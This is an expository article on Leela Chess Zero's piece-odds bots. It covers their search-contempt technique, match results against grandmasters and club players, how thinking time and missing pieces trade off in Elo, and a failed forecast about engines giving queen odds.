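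The best value of N_scl depends on the opponent. The documentation for Joshi's code, amjshl's *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, describes it as a cap on how many nodes the opponent searches and suggests 28 for queen odds, with higher values for stronger opponents. Kaufman's bot used 40. With a low value, Leela sets more traps but also blunders more, since it may overlook a strong reply that the simulated opponent didn't find in its first 40 visits. Kaufman thinks this is probably why the queen-odds bot occasionally lost material in one move.

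One of Joshi's examples from a level game shows how much damage such an error can do. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the best move would have kept the position at 0. With N_scl at only 5, Leela pushed a pawn instead. The network scored the resulting position at 0.004, but its true value was −0.82. A side whose position is already lost risks much less by playing such a move.

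A later version by Mcgowan splits the visits between ordinary search, which catches most of the blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies, which gets a larger share as the search goes on. But given enough time, the program still finds the answers to its own tricks and stops trying them. Mcgowan suggests borrowing a technique from an attack on the Go program KataGo. In that attack, the simulated opponent runs a separate search at each turn, so it can't use what the attacker has found.

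### How the bots play

Leela avoids many exchanges when giving odds, but not all. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) annotates a knight-odds game in which Leela offered to trade bishops on move 12 against an opponent rated 2354. The trade removed one of Black's active pieces, and Leela then pushed its pawns forward until Black's remaining pieces had few useful squares. Black wanted to return the extra piece for a pawn to break out, but Leela chose to keep Black's pieces shut in. It later trapped a rook in the middle of the board and won in 37 moves, even though Black had extra material for most of the game.

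Other games look more reckless. In one, Leela was already a piece and a pawn behind and kept sacrificing pawns while Black's king was stuck in the center. It also tends to choose strange pawn formations that few people have studied, some of which have nicknames on Lichess, such as the "Hungry Hungry Hippo". Knowing the usual openings is little help against these, so opponents have to start thinking, and using up time, within a few moves.

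When an attack isn't available, Leela often closes the position. In the queen-for-knight games, it would lock the pawns so that people couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back, and many then failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead. Closing the position, like seeking complications, makes the opponent's extra material hard to use. The bots that still have a queen take more risks to win.

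Leela will also settle for a draw if it is still far behind. In the sixth game of a match in March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara had an extra knight in an endgame where the only other pieces were kings and pawns. Leela gave away two pawns on consecutive moves, which left it with no legal move and drew the game by stalemate. More often it repeats the position. In a one-minute game at queen odds that Pablo Ignacio Restrepo posted in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the last capture came on move 32, and the two sides then moved their pieces back and forth for 150 moves. The developers tried to make Leela draw less often. When a network trained for rook odds went into service in November 2024, Kaufman expected it to accept draws far less readily (Blass and Kaufman, 2024, *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*).

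People also adapted to the bots. Navara played through more than 250 of Leela's games before the match, which he won 7–3, and settled on rules much like Smerdon's: keep the king safe, exchange queens, stay in quiet positions, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. Uri Blass, a regular on the forum, found that the queen-odds bot kept repeating its early moves, so he could replay the first seven from memory. Kaufman answered that changing the opening book, the settings or the network would make this harder. The bots choose some opening moves at random partly for this reason, but opponents can still exploit them, as they can any exploitative player.

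### The opponent model and the practice games

The three changes made Leela better at predicting and exploiting the mistakes of weaker players, and were not meant to make it play better against its equals. Each required information about the opponent. Contempt requires only a rating gap, the networks require examples of the moves people actually choose, and search-contempt requires an estimate of how deeply those people think.

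This led to an argument about whether the resulting moves are good chess. Kaufman and Whittington (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, disagree over whether a lost position has a "strongest" move. Kaufman says it doesn't, unless "strongest" means the move that delays checkmate longest, and that a more useful definition is the move with the best practical chances. Christopher Whittington replies that any evaluation, even a simple count of the pieces, can rank the moves, so one must rank highest. That is true, but finding the move that scores best against a particular opponent requires a model of that opponent, and Kaufman admits that Leela's model is of a bot rather than a person. He thinks of the odds bots as tuned against both strong humans and weak engines.

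Such a model is unusually easy to get in chess. Lichess has stored huge numbers of human games with the players' ratings, and Maia Chess now offers imitations of players rated from 600 to 2600 on the Lichess scale. The rules are also exact, so a computer can play hundreds of thousands of practice games from the same bad start and learn from every loss. Kaufman tests new networks and settings mainly against the imitation engines. The public bots then play real people, and by December 2025 they had played more than a million games, about 698,000 of them at queen odds.

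An opponent model can be trained without records of human games. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) presents Albatross, a program for games in which the players move at the same time. It first trains a model, through self-play alone, to play at many levels of rationality, from careless to nearly optimal. A second network then learns the best response to that model at every level. The program still needs a simulator for training, and the weak players it simulates may not make the same mistakes as people.

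## Results against masters, by missing piece and by thinking time

Since March 2024, Leela has played odds matches against grandmasters, a tournament against club players and a prize challenge open to titled players. Its operators kept improving the program over those two years, so later opponents usually faced a stronger version.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Date | Human's time | Leela–human score |
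|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara | March 2024 | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 3–7 |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | Autumn 2024 | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang | December 2024 | 10+5 at first, mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | 3+2 | 14–2 |
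| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Summer 2025 | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| A queen (human without a knight) | Kacper Drozdowski | March 2026 | 3+0 or 2+1 | 22–8 |
| A queen (human without a knight) | Felix Xie | March 2026 | 3+1 | 32–25 |
| A queen (human without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Many of these scores, and most of the commentary on them, come from Kaufman, who runs the bots, writes their opening book, tunes their settings and decides which new networks to use. Anyone can check the scores against the games on Lichess, but Kaufman's estimates of what the scores mean deserve more caution.

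### Knight odds

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, 2688 and 2687, but Navara faced a version of Leela that relied on contempt, while Liang faced one of the retrained networks. In their 3+2 games, which Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports separately, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. By the rating formula, that is a difference of about 430 Elo. Sixteen games are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Navara had prepared unusually well, so the new network may not account for all of it.

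Both grandmasters did better with more time. Navara won the first two games at 5+3, then shortened the time control to give Leela a better chance. In the first game he lost, at 3+2, he objectively kept his advantage, but according to Sadler he was so short of time that he couldn't cope with a breakthrough in the center. He later lost on the clock at 3+1, after his position had already become worse than Leela's.

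Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, announced that the match would start at 10+5, that Liang could ask for a different time control after every two games, and that the first player to win six games would win. Leela won six games, all at 3+2. Liang won one of the other four and drew three.

Lenderman did much worse at a slower time control, winning two and drawing two of 18 games at 15+10. Marcogio9 calls the match unofficial and notes that no grandmaster had yet lost an official knight-odds match at that speed. At about the same time, an anonymous grandmaster from Israel scored 4.5–4.5 against the bot at 15+5. It is unclear why the two grandmasters' results differed so much under similar conditions, but neither was playing in a formal event.

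By early 2025, Leela could give nearly anyone knight odds in blitz. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine games in one sitting and drew only one, as Kaufman reports in an exchange with Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Nakamura planned to play three games in May, won the first, lost the next two, and kept playing in the hope of a second win. He played 16 games without winning again, and at one point lost ten in a row.

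Nakamura's result was still unusually good. Guier (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, quotes a post in which Kaufman says players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win. David Paravyan, another strong grandmaster, played well over a hundred blitz games before winning one. Kaufman also thinks 14–2 exaggerates the difference, because Nakamura resigned some games early when he was interested only in a second win. A more patient player might have lost 13–3.

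Leela played all its games against Nakamura without the kingside knight, which seems to be a smaller handicap than playing without the queenside one. In Sadler's statistics for March 2024, Leela's performance rating was 2901 without the kingside knight and 2818 without the queenside one, though the first figure comes from fewer games. Benjamin's match, which alternated between the two, showed the same pattern.

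That match was the first at knight odds with a classical time control. Benjamin, a former US champion who advised IBM when its computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated 2473, down from a peak of 2620. He had 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela searched 20,000 nodes per move, which took about a second. Earlier in the same thread, Kaufman (2024) expected Leela to win at rapid speed but didn't want to predict the result with this much time.

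Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. The operators then raised the limit to 30,000 nodes, or about a second and a half per move, and Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew four. It drew the last from a losing endgame, so Benjamin won the match by only one point. Kaufman says the improvement after the change could be a coincidence. But the bot then played about 500 games online without a loss, and its results against strong players suggest the extra search helped. One of these players, an International Master with a FIDE rating of 2454, won two and lost 169 of 177 recent games, most of them at 3+2.

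Benjamin therefore beat a version that was still improving quickly. About a month later, the operators added search-contempt, which makes the simulated opponent keep making mistakes.

### Rook odds and the queen-for-knight challenge

Nakamura switched to rook odds in the summer of 2025 and expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. He also moved first, as White, in eight of the 14 games. He won two, drew five and lost seven, raising his score from 12.5% at knight odds to 32%. He blamed some of the losses on frustration, but both of his wins came near the end. The bots ran on a faster graphics card than in the knight-odds match, though Kaufman thinks this helped Leela only modestly. Nakamura also drew a bullet match at full queen odds.

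The queen-for-knight challenge in March 2026 was meant for players of nearly that strength. The operators of Leela Chess Zero offered $300 to the first identified titled player with a Lichess blitz rating over 2500 who won more games than they lost in 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela had White. At first the time control was 3+0, with 2+1 and 1+2 also allowed. Several International Masters and a grandmaster tried on the first day, and after 300 games Leela was scoring over 86%. The operators then allowed 3+1, and nearly everyone switched to it.

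Players with the International Master or grandmaster title, plus one well-known National Master, played more than 400 games at 3+1. Only Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, won more games than he lost, and even he had a losing score on his first day. Felix Xie, an International Master, came second with 44%. Two other International Masters scored around 30%, and nobody else came close. The grandmasters who failed to win the prize included Max Warmerdam, Keith Arkell and Jorden van Foreest, though van Foreest played only three games.

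Leela tended to repeat moves when far behind, which made draws fairly easy to get. But draws didn't help anyone win the prize, so some players probably took risks they would have avoided if a draw had been worth half a point. Leela's score may therefore overstate how well it played.

A second challenge, at two-knight odds, began on March 21, 2026. The time control was 3+0, and the prize would go to the first player to achieve a plus score with at least ten wins. When the operators announced the challenge, they said they would move to 3+1 only if several top blitz players failed at 3+0. They thought the winner would probably need to be about as strong as Xiong, although Drozdowski had beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

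Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that people make too many simple oversights in blitz for the scores to prove anything, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players seldom agree to long games for small prizes. Unknown amateurs might agree, but they have less to lose by secretly using an engine, and cheating is much harder to detect in slow games than in blitz. He also said that the bots won partly through human blunders and partly by outplaying people over many moves, although at full queen odds the human usually has to make a fairly obvious mistake to lose.

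Whittington is right that a blitz score shows little about what a master could do with an hour to think, but it does measure how often strong players make mistakes when they must decide quickly. Separating Leela's skill from the human's shortage of time required slow, in-person games with money at stake.

### The Jerusalem tournament

In *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, Blass (June 2025) pointed out that there was no data on how the bots would do at 90+30. Even Benjamin had played with less time. Blass then organized a tournament at this time control and paid for part of it.

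The tournament took place on November 29 at a chess club in Jerusalem, where 19 players each played two games. They generally used real boards and entered each move on Lichess only after deciding on it. According to Leela Chess Zero, the organizers paid for both wins and draws so that people would play seriously, and the setting ruled out cheating. Few of the online games had either safeguard.

Leela gave rook odds to 17 of the players, whose FIDE ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463. They included two International Masters, three FIDE Masters and four National Masters. Leela won 18 of their 31 games, drew eight and lost five, for a performance rating of 2321. Twelve of the 17 were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings, so Leela's performance was probably somewhat better than 2321.

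Two players won at rook odds in the first round, including the highest-rated player, Yannay Ben Ari, so they received only knight odds in the second. Leela beat both. The players who remained at rook odds were a slightly weaker group, but they still won three of their 14 games.

Leela did worse at two-knight odds, with one win, three draws and one loss against much lower-rated players. Its performance rating was only 1743, but three of the five games were against children aged 12 or 13, whose ratings may have been far out of date, and one of the draws was due to a computer crash. These five games are very weak evidence of how large the two-knight handicap is.

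At rook odds, all five human winners simplified into winning endgames. One had a queen against a rook but needed a long time to win because the players also had opposite-colored bishops. Leela's wins rarely followed an obvious blunder. It kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until its opponent made a more serious mistake and the game became close, then usually won after the opponent made further small errors. The operators believe that masters can usually solve such problems given enough time, but that Leela set so many that people eventually missed something or ran short of time.

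Lichess also gives each player an accuracy score, based on a comparison with Stockfish. Nobody won with less than 97%. Some players lost with scores as high as 90–92%, and the highest score in a drawn game was 94%.

The 97% figure makes winning with an extra rook sound harder than it was. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces the player's chances of winning. A player who is far ahead can often choose a second-best move without hurting those chances much, so anyone who keeps a large lead will almost automatically have high accuracy. The losers' scores are more informative, because they show that a person could have an extra rook and up to two hours to think, play fairly accurately for most of the game, and still lose because of a few mistakes.

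### Informal games online

Most of the bots' million games were played under looser conditions. When Leela Chess Zero launched the first bot, games were unrated and people could play without a Lichess account. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an outside analysis of games in which Leela starts at least two pieces down, suggests that such games make the engine look stronger than it is. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing find it interesting and continue. Leela also replies quickly, and people tend to copy its speed even when they have plenty of time. A commenter adds that people may resign early because nothing is at stake and Leela will always accept another game. The analysis includes a guess that these effects raise Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

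One user also distorted the results at the largest handicap, a queen and both rooks, by playing more than a thousand games. Those games produced a visible spike in the results for players rated 1400–1499.

Other effects favor the humans. Some may use engines, and some improve a great deal with practice. The grandmaster who plays as "Mikulas" lost his first five blitz games at queen odds, but after hundreds of games he was ahead. He then scored nearly even at the faster 2+2 time control. A newcomer of the same strength would probably do much worse.

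Raw percentages from online games can also hide the effect of time. In Sadler's statistics for March 2024, Leela scored 92% in bullet, 92% in blitz and 93% in rapid without its queenside knight. The extra time may still have helped Leela's opponents, because different people chose each time control and only 61 of the games were rapid, so the rapid players may have been weaker.

### What thinking time is worth

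A slower time control mostly helps the human in these games, because the operators limit how many nodes Leela searches. The bot also doesn't adjust for the human's clock or rating. It assumes an opponent of a fixed level for each handicap. At queen odds, Kaufman says, that level might correspond to a grandmaster playing bullet, an International Master playing blitz or a FIDE Master playing rapid.

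This makes it possible to estimate how much the extra time is worth to the human. Over 40 moves, a player at 3+2 has 3 minutes plus 80 seconds, or 4.3 minutes. At 90+30 the total is 110 minutes, about 25 times as much. Since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 25, this is 4.7 doublings. (The result hardly changes for longer games: over 70 moves, it is 4.6.)

The Leela Chess Zero project counts 59 blitz games, most of them at 3+2, in which Leela gave rook odds to grandmasters in the world's top 50. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against opponents with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. This is 588 points above its performance in Jerusalem, which means its performance fell by 126 Elo for each doubling of the human's time. The operators round the gap to 600, which gives about 130 Elo per doubling.

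The same calculation works for other estimates. Some of the figures below are judgments by Kaufman or the operators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

| Comparison | Basis | Doublings of time | Elo difference | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+2 and 90+30, rook odds | Game results | 4.7 | 588 | 126 |
| The same, counting only titled players in Jerusalem | Game results | 4.7 | 492 | 105 |
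| 3+2 and 90+30, ordinary chess | Operators' summary of usual estimates | 4.7 | about 500 | 107 |
| 3+2 and 10+5 | Kaufman's judgment | 1.6 | about 200 | 123 |
| 45+30 and 90+30 | Operators' judgment | 0.8 | about 100 | 132 |

The figure of 130 is probably too high. The blitz games were mostly informal, while the players in Jerusalem were competing for prizes, so some of the difference may be due to effort. Many of the Jerusalem players were probably underrated, which makes Leela's classical performance look too low. Leela was also sharing one computer among many games, and it did better against the stronger players. Among titled players alone, the blitz–classical gap is about the same as the usual estimate for ordinary chess. The results therefore don't firmly support the operators' suggestion that odds games make the gap larger.

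Older figures from the Leela team are even less consistent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, puts the knight-odds bot at about 3000 in blitz and 2800 in rapid on the Lichess scale, or 2700 and 2630 on FIDE's. At the midpoint of each range of time controls, rapid players had about 2.4 times as long as blitz players, or 1.3 doublings. The bot's rating therefore fell by roughly 155 Lichess points per doubling, but only about 55 FIDE points. The team had few games against players with FIDE ratings over 2500, so its conversion between the scales was uncertain at the bot's level.

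Extra seconds seem to help more when the human has almost no time left. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance was over 100 Elo higher at the faster time controls than at 3+1. Over a 70-move game, 3+1 gives a player 39% more time than 3+0, which is about half a doubling, so the difference works out to more than 200 Elo per doubling. Some of the difference must be due to practice, since most of the slower games came later. But wins against Leela took so many moves that, without added seconds, many people would have had almost no time for the endgame.

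Bullet games at queen odds show a similar effect. Between mid-November 2024 and late January 2025, Leela played 446 games at 1+0 with White against players rated over 3000 in Lichess bullet. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. According to Kaufman, even the best players needed either a second minute or one extra second per move to win more games than they lost. Kaufman, then 78, generally lost to Leela at queen odds in blitz and won in rapid.

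The Leela team concludes that anyone who can beat the bot at a slow speed has a "fair time control", at which they would score 50%. Nakamura's 14–2 loss at knight odds implies a gap of 338 Elo. At 125 Elo per doubling of thinking time, he would need 2.7 doublings, or about 28 minutes for 40 moves, as in a 25+5 game. If 13–3 is a fairer score, the gap is 255 Elo and he would need about 18 minutes, roughly a 15+5 game. Kaufman first suggested 10+5 for Nakamura. After another forum user questioned whether so small a change could be worth 338 Elo, he said only that such a match might at least be close.

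Thinking time can be converted into material in the same way. In late 2024 the Leela Chess Zero developers estimated that one point of material was worth about 70 Elo in these games. At that rate, doubling the human's time is worth somewhat less than two points, and going from 3+2 to 90+30 is worth seven or eight, almost as much as an extra queen. The comparison is rough, because the 70 Elo estimate comes from informal games and may not hold for the strongest players. But it suggests that the time control matters about as much as the choice of piece, and that a result at rook odds means little without the time control.

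### Taking time away from the engine

In the later games against Benjamin, Leela spent about a second and a half on each move, or one minute over 40 moves, while Benjamin had 80 minutes for the same number. Despite having far less time, Leela still had the advantage in amount of calculation, because it examined 30,000 positions per move, far more than any person could consider in an hour.

An engine with all its pieces needs little thinking time against masters. Before the odds bots, the nearest thing to a pure time handicap was Rybka's July 2007 rematch with Jaan Ehlvest, in which Rybka had less time and didn't lose a game. Kaufman expects Leela's knight-odds network, if given all its pieces, to win every game against any human, except perhaps for a single draw in many thousands.

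However, very short time limits can also weaken an engine's play. In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang, a specialist in very fast chess, played an early version of Leela that ran on an ordinary graphics card. Both sides had all their pieces and the same time. Lichess's *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang lost all six games at 15+2 and 5+2, then drew three of eight at 1+0. In another 30 games, most with 15 seconds per side, he drew three and won one. He scored 4 points out of 44 in total, all in the fastest games.

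In the game Tang won, Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a capture that lost its queen to a simple two-move trick. Its network gave the capture a 90% probability of being the right move and Tang's winning reply only 10%. Leela had to rely on these probabilities because it had too little time to search. Lichess estimates that a quarter of a second would have been enough for the search to find the mistake.

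Networks have since become much better at choosing moves without search. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a program in which a Leela network processes the position and a small language model writes a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the researchers rate the Leela network at 2987, presumably without search, and the whole program at 2697. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

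## How much skill a missing piece offsets, and where skill stops being enough

At a given time control, each handicap has a break-even rating, the rating a person would need to score 50% against Leela. Comparing these ratings shows how many Elo points Leela loses with each missing piece. In March 2025, just after the search-contempt upgrade, Kaufman used the bots' Lichess games to estimate the break-even blitz ratings for serious play at 5+3. After the Jerusalem tournament, he made similar estimates for classical chess at 90+30, which Leela Chess Zero published on FIDE's scale.

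| Leela starts without | Opening value in pawns | Break-even in blitz (Lichess rating) | Break-even in classical (FIDE rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 | 3200 | 2600 |
| A rook | 4 | 3050 | 2400 |
| A queen (human without a knight) | 5 | 2800 | – |
| Two knights | 6 | – | 2000 |
| A queen | 8 | 2550 | – |

The values come from Kaufman's revised scale for the starting position, added or subtracted for the two combined handicaps. Two of the ratings are less well supported than the rest. The 2800 rating dates from a year later, after the queen-for-knight challenge. The 2000 rating is Kaufman's guess about experienced adults, and it is well above the result of the five two-knight games in Jerusalem.

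Magnus Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131 at the time of the first estimates, so Kaufman expected even Carlsen to lose a 5+3 match at knight odds. He thought perhaps the top five blitz players in the world could win such a match at rook odds.

Going from knight odds to queen odds adds five pawns to the handicap and lowers the blitz break-even by 650 points, or 130 per pawn. In classical chess, going from one knight to two adds three pawns and lowers the break-even by 600 points, or 200 per pawn. The difference is probably partly because people with more time make better use of extra material. The two columns are also on different rating scales, which could explain some of it.

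The Leela developers' figure of 70 Elo per point is lower than both. They meant it to cover handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks, where the opponents are much weaker. In the same announcement, they put the gap between queen-for-knight odds and full queen odds at more than 400 Elo for the bots then running. These handicaps differ by three points on the developers' scale, which gives over 130 Elo per point. The exchange rate therefore seems to depend on the size of the handicap.

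Kaufman also adds about 100 Elo points to both of the main classical estimates when the game is Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order and players can't rely on prepared openings. At 200 Elo per pawn, knowing the openings is worth about half a pawn to the human.

### Why an extra knight is worth more to a master

Kaufman was rated about 2400 in 2008 and had played many knight-odds games against students. He estimated that he would score evenly when giving a knight to a player rated around 1800, which makes the knight worth about 600 Elo points. By his estimate, a player rated 1800 could give a knight to one rated 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. He thought the knight was worth about 1,000 points when the player receiving it was near International Master level, and that it might be worth 50 among average eight-year-olds.

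His explanation was that weaker players are more likely to blunder one or more pieces. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two equally good players blunder pieces at random, and one of them starts a piece ahead. Whoever has more pieces at the end wins, and equal numbers mean a draw.

| Pieces each player blunders per game, on average | Score of the player who starts a piece ahead | Value of the extra piece |
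|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | about 100 Elo |
| 0.2 | 92% | about 420 Elo |
| 0.02 | 99% | about 800 Elo |

The last column is the rating difference that would produce the same score in a normal game. The blunder rates are invented, and the model accounts only for lost pieces, but it gives the same pattern as Kaufman's estimates. Beginners give away so many pieces that a head start of one hardly matters. Between very strong players, the extra piece usually lasts until the end and decides the game.

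This also explains why the exchange rate falls as handicaps grow. A larger handicap evens the game against a weaker opponent, who benefits less from each additional piece. In January 2024 Kaufman estimated which players would have an even 10+10 game against Carlsen, whose rating he rounded to 2900.

| Carlsen starts without | Break-even rating | Elo per pawn since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
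| Nothing | 2900 | – |
| The pawn in front of the king's bishop | 2600 | 300 |
| A knight | 2200 | 200 |
| A queen (Carlsen playing Black) | 1400 | 160 |
| A queen and a knight | 1200 | 67 |
| A queen and both knights | 1000 | 67 |

The first missing pawn offsets 300 of Carlsen's rating points, while the last two missing knights together offset 400. These figures are all one expert's judgment, and hardly anybody has tested the larger handicaps in serious games between humans.

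*Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) estimated piece values from ordinary games instead. Pav took about four million Lichess games from 2013 and 2014, in which both players were rated at least 1200 and had at least five minutes, and recorded the position at a random point in each. He modeled the log-odds of winning as a sum of terms for the rating difference, the first-move advantage, whose turn it is, and the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Because ratings and pieces appear in the same sum, each piece's value can be expressed in rating points.

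Between about the fifth and tenth moves, a pawn was worth roughly 25 rating points, a knight or bishop 100, a rook 175 and a queen 375. These values are far below Kaufman's, probably because a player who is a knight down on move seven of a normal game has often given it up for an attack or is about to win it back. Pav removed positions in which the next move was a capture, but that excludes only some of these cases. An odds giver gets nothing in return for the missing piece, so the true value of a handicap is probably much higher. In Fischer random games, the same method gave 175 points for a knight and 550 for a queen.

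By moves 35 to 40, a knight was worth about 260 points and a queen 800, more than twice as much as in the opening. The rating difference mattered less as the game went on, and by moves 45 to 50 a 400-point advantage helped only about as much as a 215-point advantage would in the model's rating formula. Pav's explanation is that many positions are more or less decided by then, whoever is playing. An odds giver therefore has to use its extra skill early, before the endgame makes the missing piece a bigger disadvantage.

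### A failed forecast about queen odds

The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicted the result of a match at queen odds by converting material into Elo at a fixed rate. It put AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and, using Kaufman's figure, a pawn at about 200. Without its queen, AlphaZero would then play at about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. The post concluded that even superhuman ability cannot make up for a disadvantage as large as a missing queen.

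The calculation, 3500 − 10 × 200 = 1500, counts the queen as ten pawns. Kaufman's opening value of eight would give 1900. If 1500 is correct, the engine is 1,000 points below the grandmaster and should score about 0.3%.

Kaufman estimated in 2025 that a player needed a FIDE rating of about 2350 to score more than 50% against the queen-odds bot in ordinary blitz (5+0 or 3+2), about 850 points above the forecast. He put the requirement at about 2550 for 1+1. At 1+0 the required level was Nakamura's, and nobody else had reached even 40%. A reply to Kaufman adds that individuals vary a lot because queen odds is not quite the same game as chess. Some players rated below 2200 may beat the bot regularly while some above 2400 do not.

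In July 2025 Jaan Ehlvest, aged 63 and rated 2532, played four games against Leela with an extra queen, with three minutes per player and no increment. Kaufman reports that Leela won three and lost one. If Leela had been playing at a 1500 rating, the chance of it winning three would have been about one in 14 million. Ehlvest thought he lost mainly because he played too quickly, as if he had two minutes instead of three.

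The forecast did not mention blitz, though, and may well be right about slow games. Blitz and classical results differ by roughly 500 to 600 Elo, so a blitz break-even of 2350 suggests a classical break-even of about 1750 to 1850. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then score about 98%. Nobody has played a serious classical match at queen odds against Leela, but Kaufman agrees that strong players can win with an extra queen if they have enough time.

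A rating of 1500 was too high for an ordinary engine. titotal, with an estimated strength of 1100, won nine of the first ten games against Stockfish 14 at queen odds. This implies that Stockfish's effective rating was about 700, and very probably below 1100. Without a queen, one top engine played like a beginner and another played blitz like a FIDE Master. Time limits and small samples explain some of the difference, but it is much too large for one Elo value for a queen to fit both engines.

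The forecast's main mistake was to assume that the disadvantage of a missing piece depends only on which piece it is. It also depends on how well the opponent uses the extra material, how long they have to think, and how good the odds giver is at inducing mistakes. This last factor has changed most. Kaufman recalls that around 2015 the best engine could barely give knight odds to players rated 2100 in classical chess. He now estimates 2600 for Leela, a gain of about 500 points at the same handicap.

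The starting rating of 3500 is also uncertain, because it comes mostly from games between engines. Small differences in strength that decide those games may not matter against people, and an engine's ability to set traps for people hardly affects its rating.

Kaufman's own forecasts also set the limit too low. According to the table he published in January 2024, even a perfect engine, which he put at 4000 on Chess.com's scale, couldn't give queen odds to a player rated 1800 in a 10+10 game. By that December, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that its queen-odds bot was performing at between 2000 and 2700 on Lichess, depending on the time control. In March 2025 Kaufman wrote that the team kept passing what it had thought were the limits, and that ten years earlier people would have thought giving queen odds to a grandmaster was a joke.

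### When too few pieces are left

Leela still can't overcome some handicaps, even against weak players. The LeelaPieceOdds bot offers handicaps ranging from two knights to a queen and both rooks. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* estimates the break-even rating for each by fitting a curve to the share of games won by players at different ratings and finding where it crosses 50%. Few strong players had tried the bot at two-knight odds in blitz, so the curve had to be extended beyond the data, and the estimate came out too high. The other estimates are probably too high as well, because they come from informal online games, which tend to make Leela look stronger than it is.

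One commenter on the analysis, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, played against Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. They drew once by stalemate and won on about the ninth attempt, after about 40 minutes in total. They had read a few chess books as a child, and credited the standard advice to keep pieces defended and trade when ahead.

Leela began those games with only a queen, two rooks and its pawns. Once one of those three pieces was gone, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check that each was harmless. The reader expected to lose if Leela were missing a queen and a knight instead. Both handicaps are worth 12 points by the usual count, but the second would leave Leela with five pieces rather than three.

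The number of pieces matters because most tactics need at least two, for example one to attack a square and another to protect the attacker. The seven pieces a side starts with, not counting the king and pawns, form 21 different pairs. Five pieces form 10 pairs, three form 3, and two form 1. Counting pairs is a crude measure of how much trouble a side can cause, but it shows how quickly its options shrink as pieces come off. With two pieces left, Leela can't keep setting the problems that win its games at rook odds.

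A player with only a king can't give checkmate, so no amount of skill will win the game. The best possible result is a draw, usually by stalemate. According to the analysis, Leela usually loses once it is down to a couple of pieces, but it escaped with stalemate a couple of times when the author became careless.

### Practice on both sides

Break-even ratings also change as people get used to playing with extra material. Jeffery Xiong, who won the queen-for-knight challenge after a losing first day, told the organizers that playing many one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot beforehand had helped, according to Leela Chess Zero. Another commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds data, rated about 2470 in blitz, lost the first couple of games at queen odds and 5+3, but gradually learned how to play and was ahead after about 70 games. That score slightly overstates how well the commenter did,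 because the commenter stopped once it passed 50%. Even so, the commenter's rating was about 80 points below Kaufman's break-even estimate of 2550 for that handicap and speed.

Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who had been playing the bots for nearly a year, posted two wins from August 2025 in the same thread as Kaufman's report on Ehlvest. Both were one-minute games at queen odds, and Restrepo's Lichess rating was 2022. He began both with the same six moves, which lock the center in White's version of the Stonewall formation that Smerdon used against Komodo. Restrepo chose which games to post, and Leela had Black, its weaker color, so the wins are poor evidence of his average score. But they show that a player far below the break-even rating can sometimes win with a simple plan that avoids complications.

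Leela can't learn from a particular opponent in this way, because its networks change only when volunteers retrain them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a future version could study a player's past games and predict their likely mistakes. Kaufman, in a comment Hilhorst quotes in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way in different time controls?*, says the bot might play even better if it knew the opponent's true rating and how much time was left on the clock. The best possible odds player could therefore probably achieve higher break-even ratings than the present ones.

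### A receiver with an engine

An odds receiver who consulted an ordinary engine would need hardly any practice. Leela's wins at large handicaps all depend on the receiver's mistakes, and an engine would prevent nearly all of those mistakes. Suppose the receiver faces five serious traps in a game. A person who avoids each one 80% of the time gets through all five in 33% of games (0.8⁵), while a person using an engine that avoids each one 99.9% of the time gets through all five in 99.5%.

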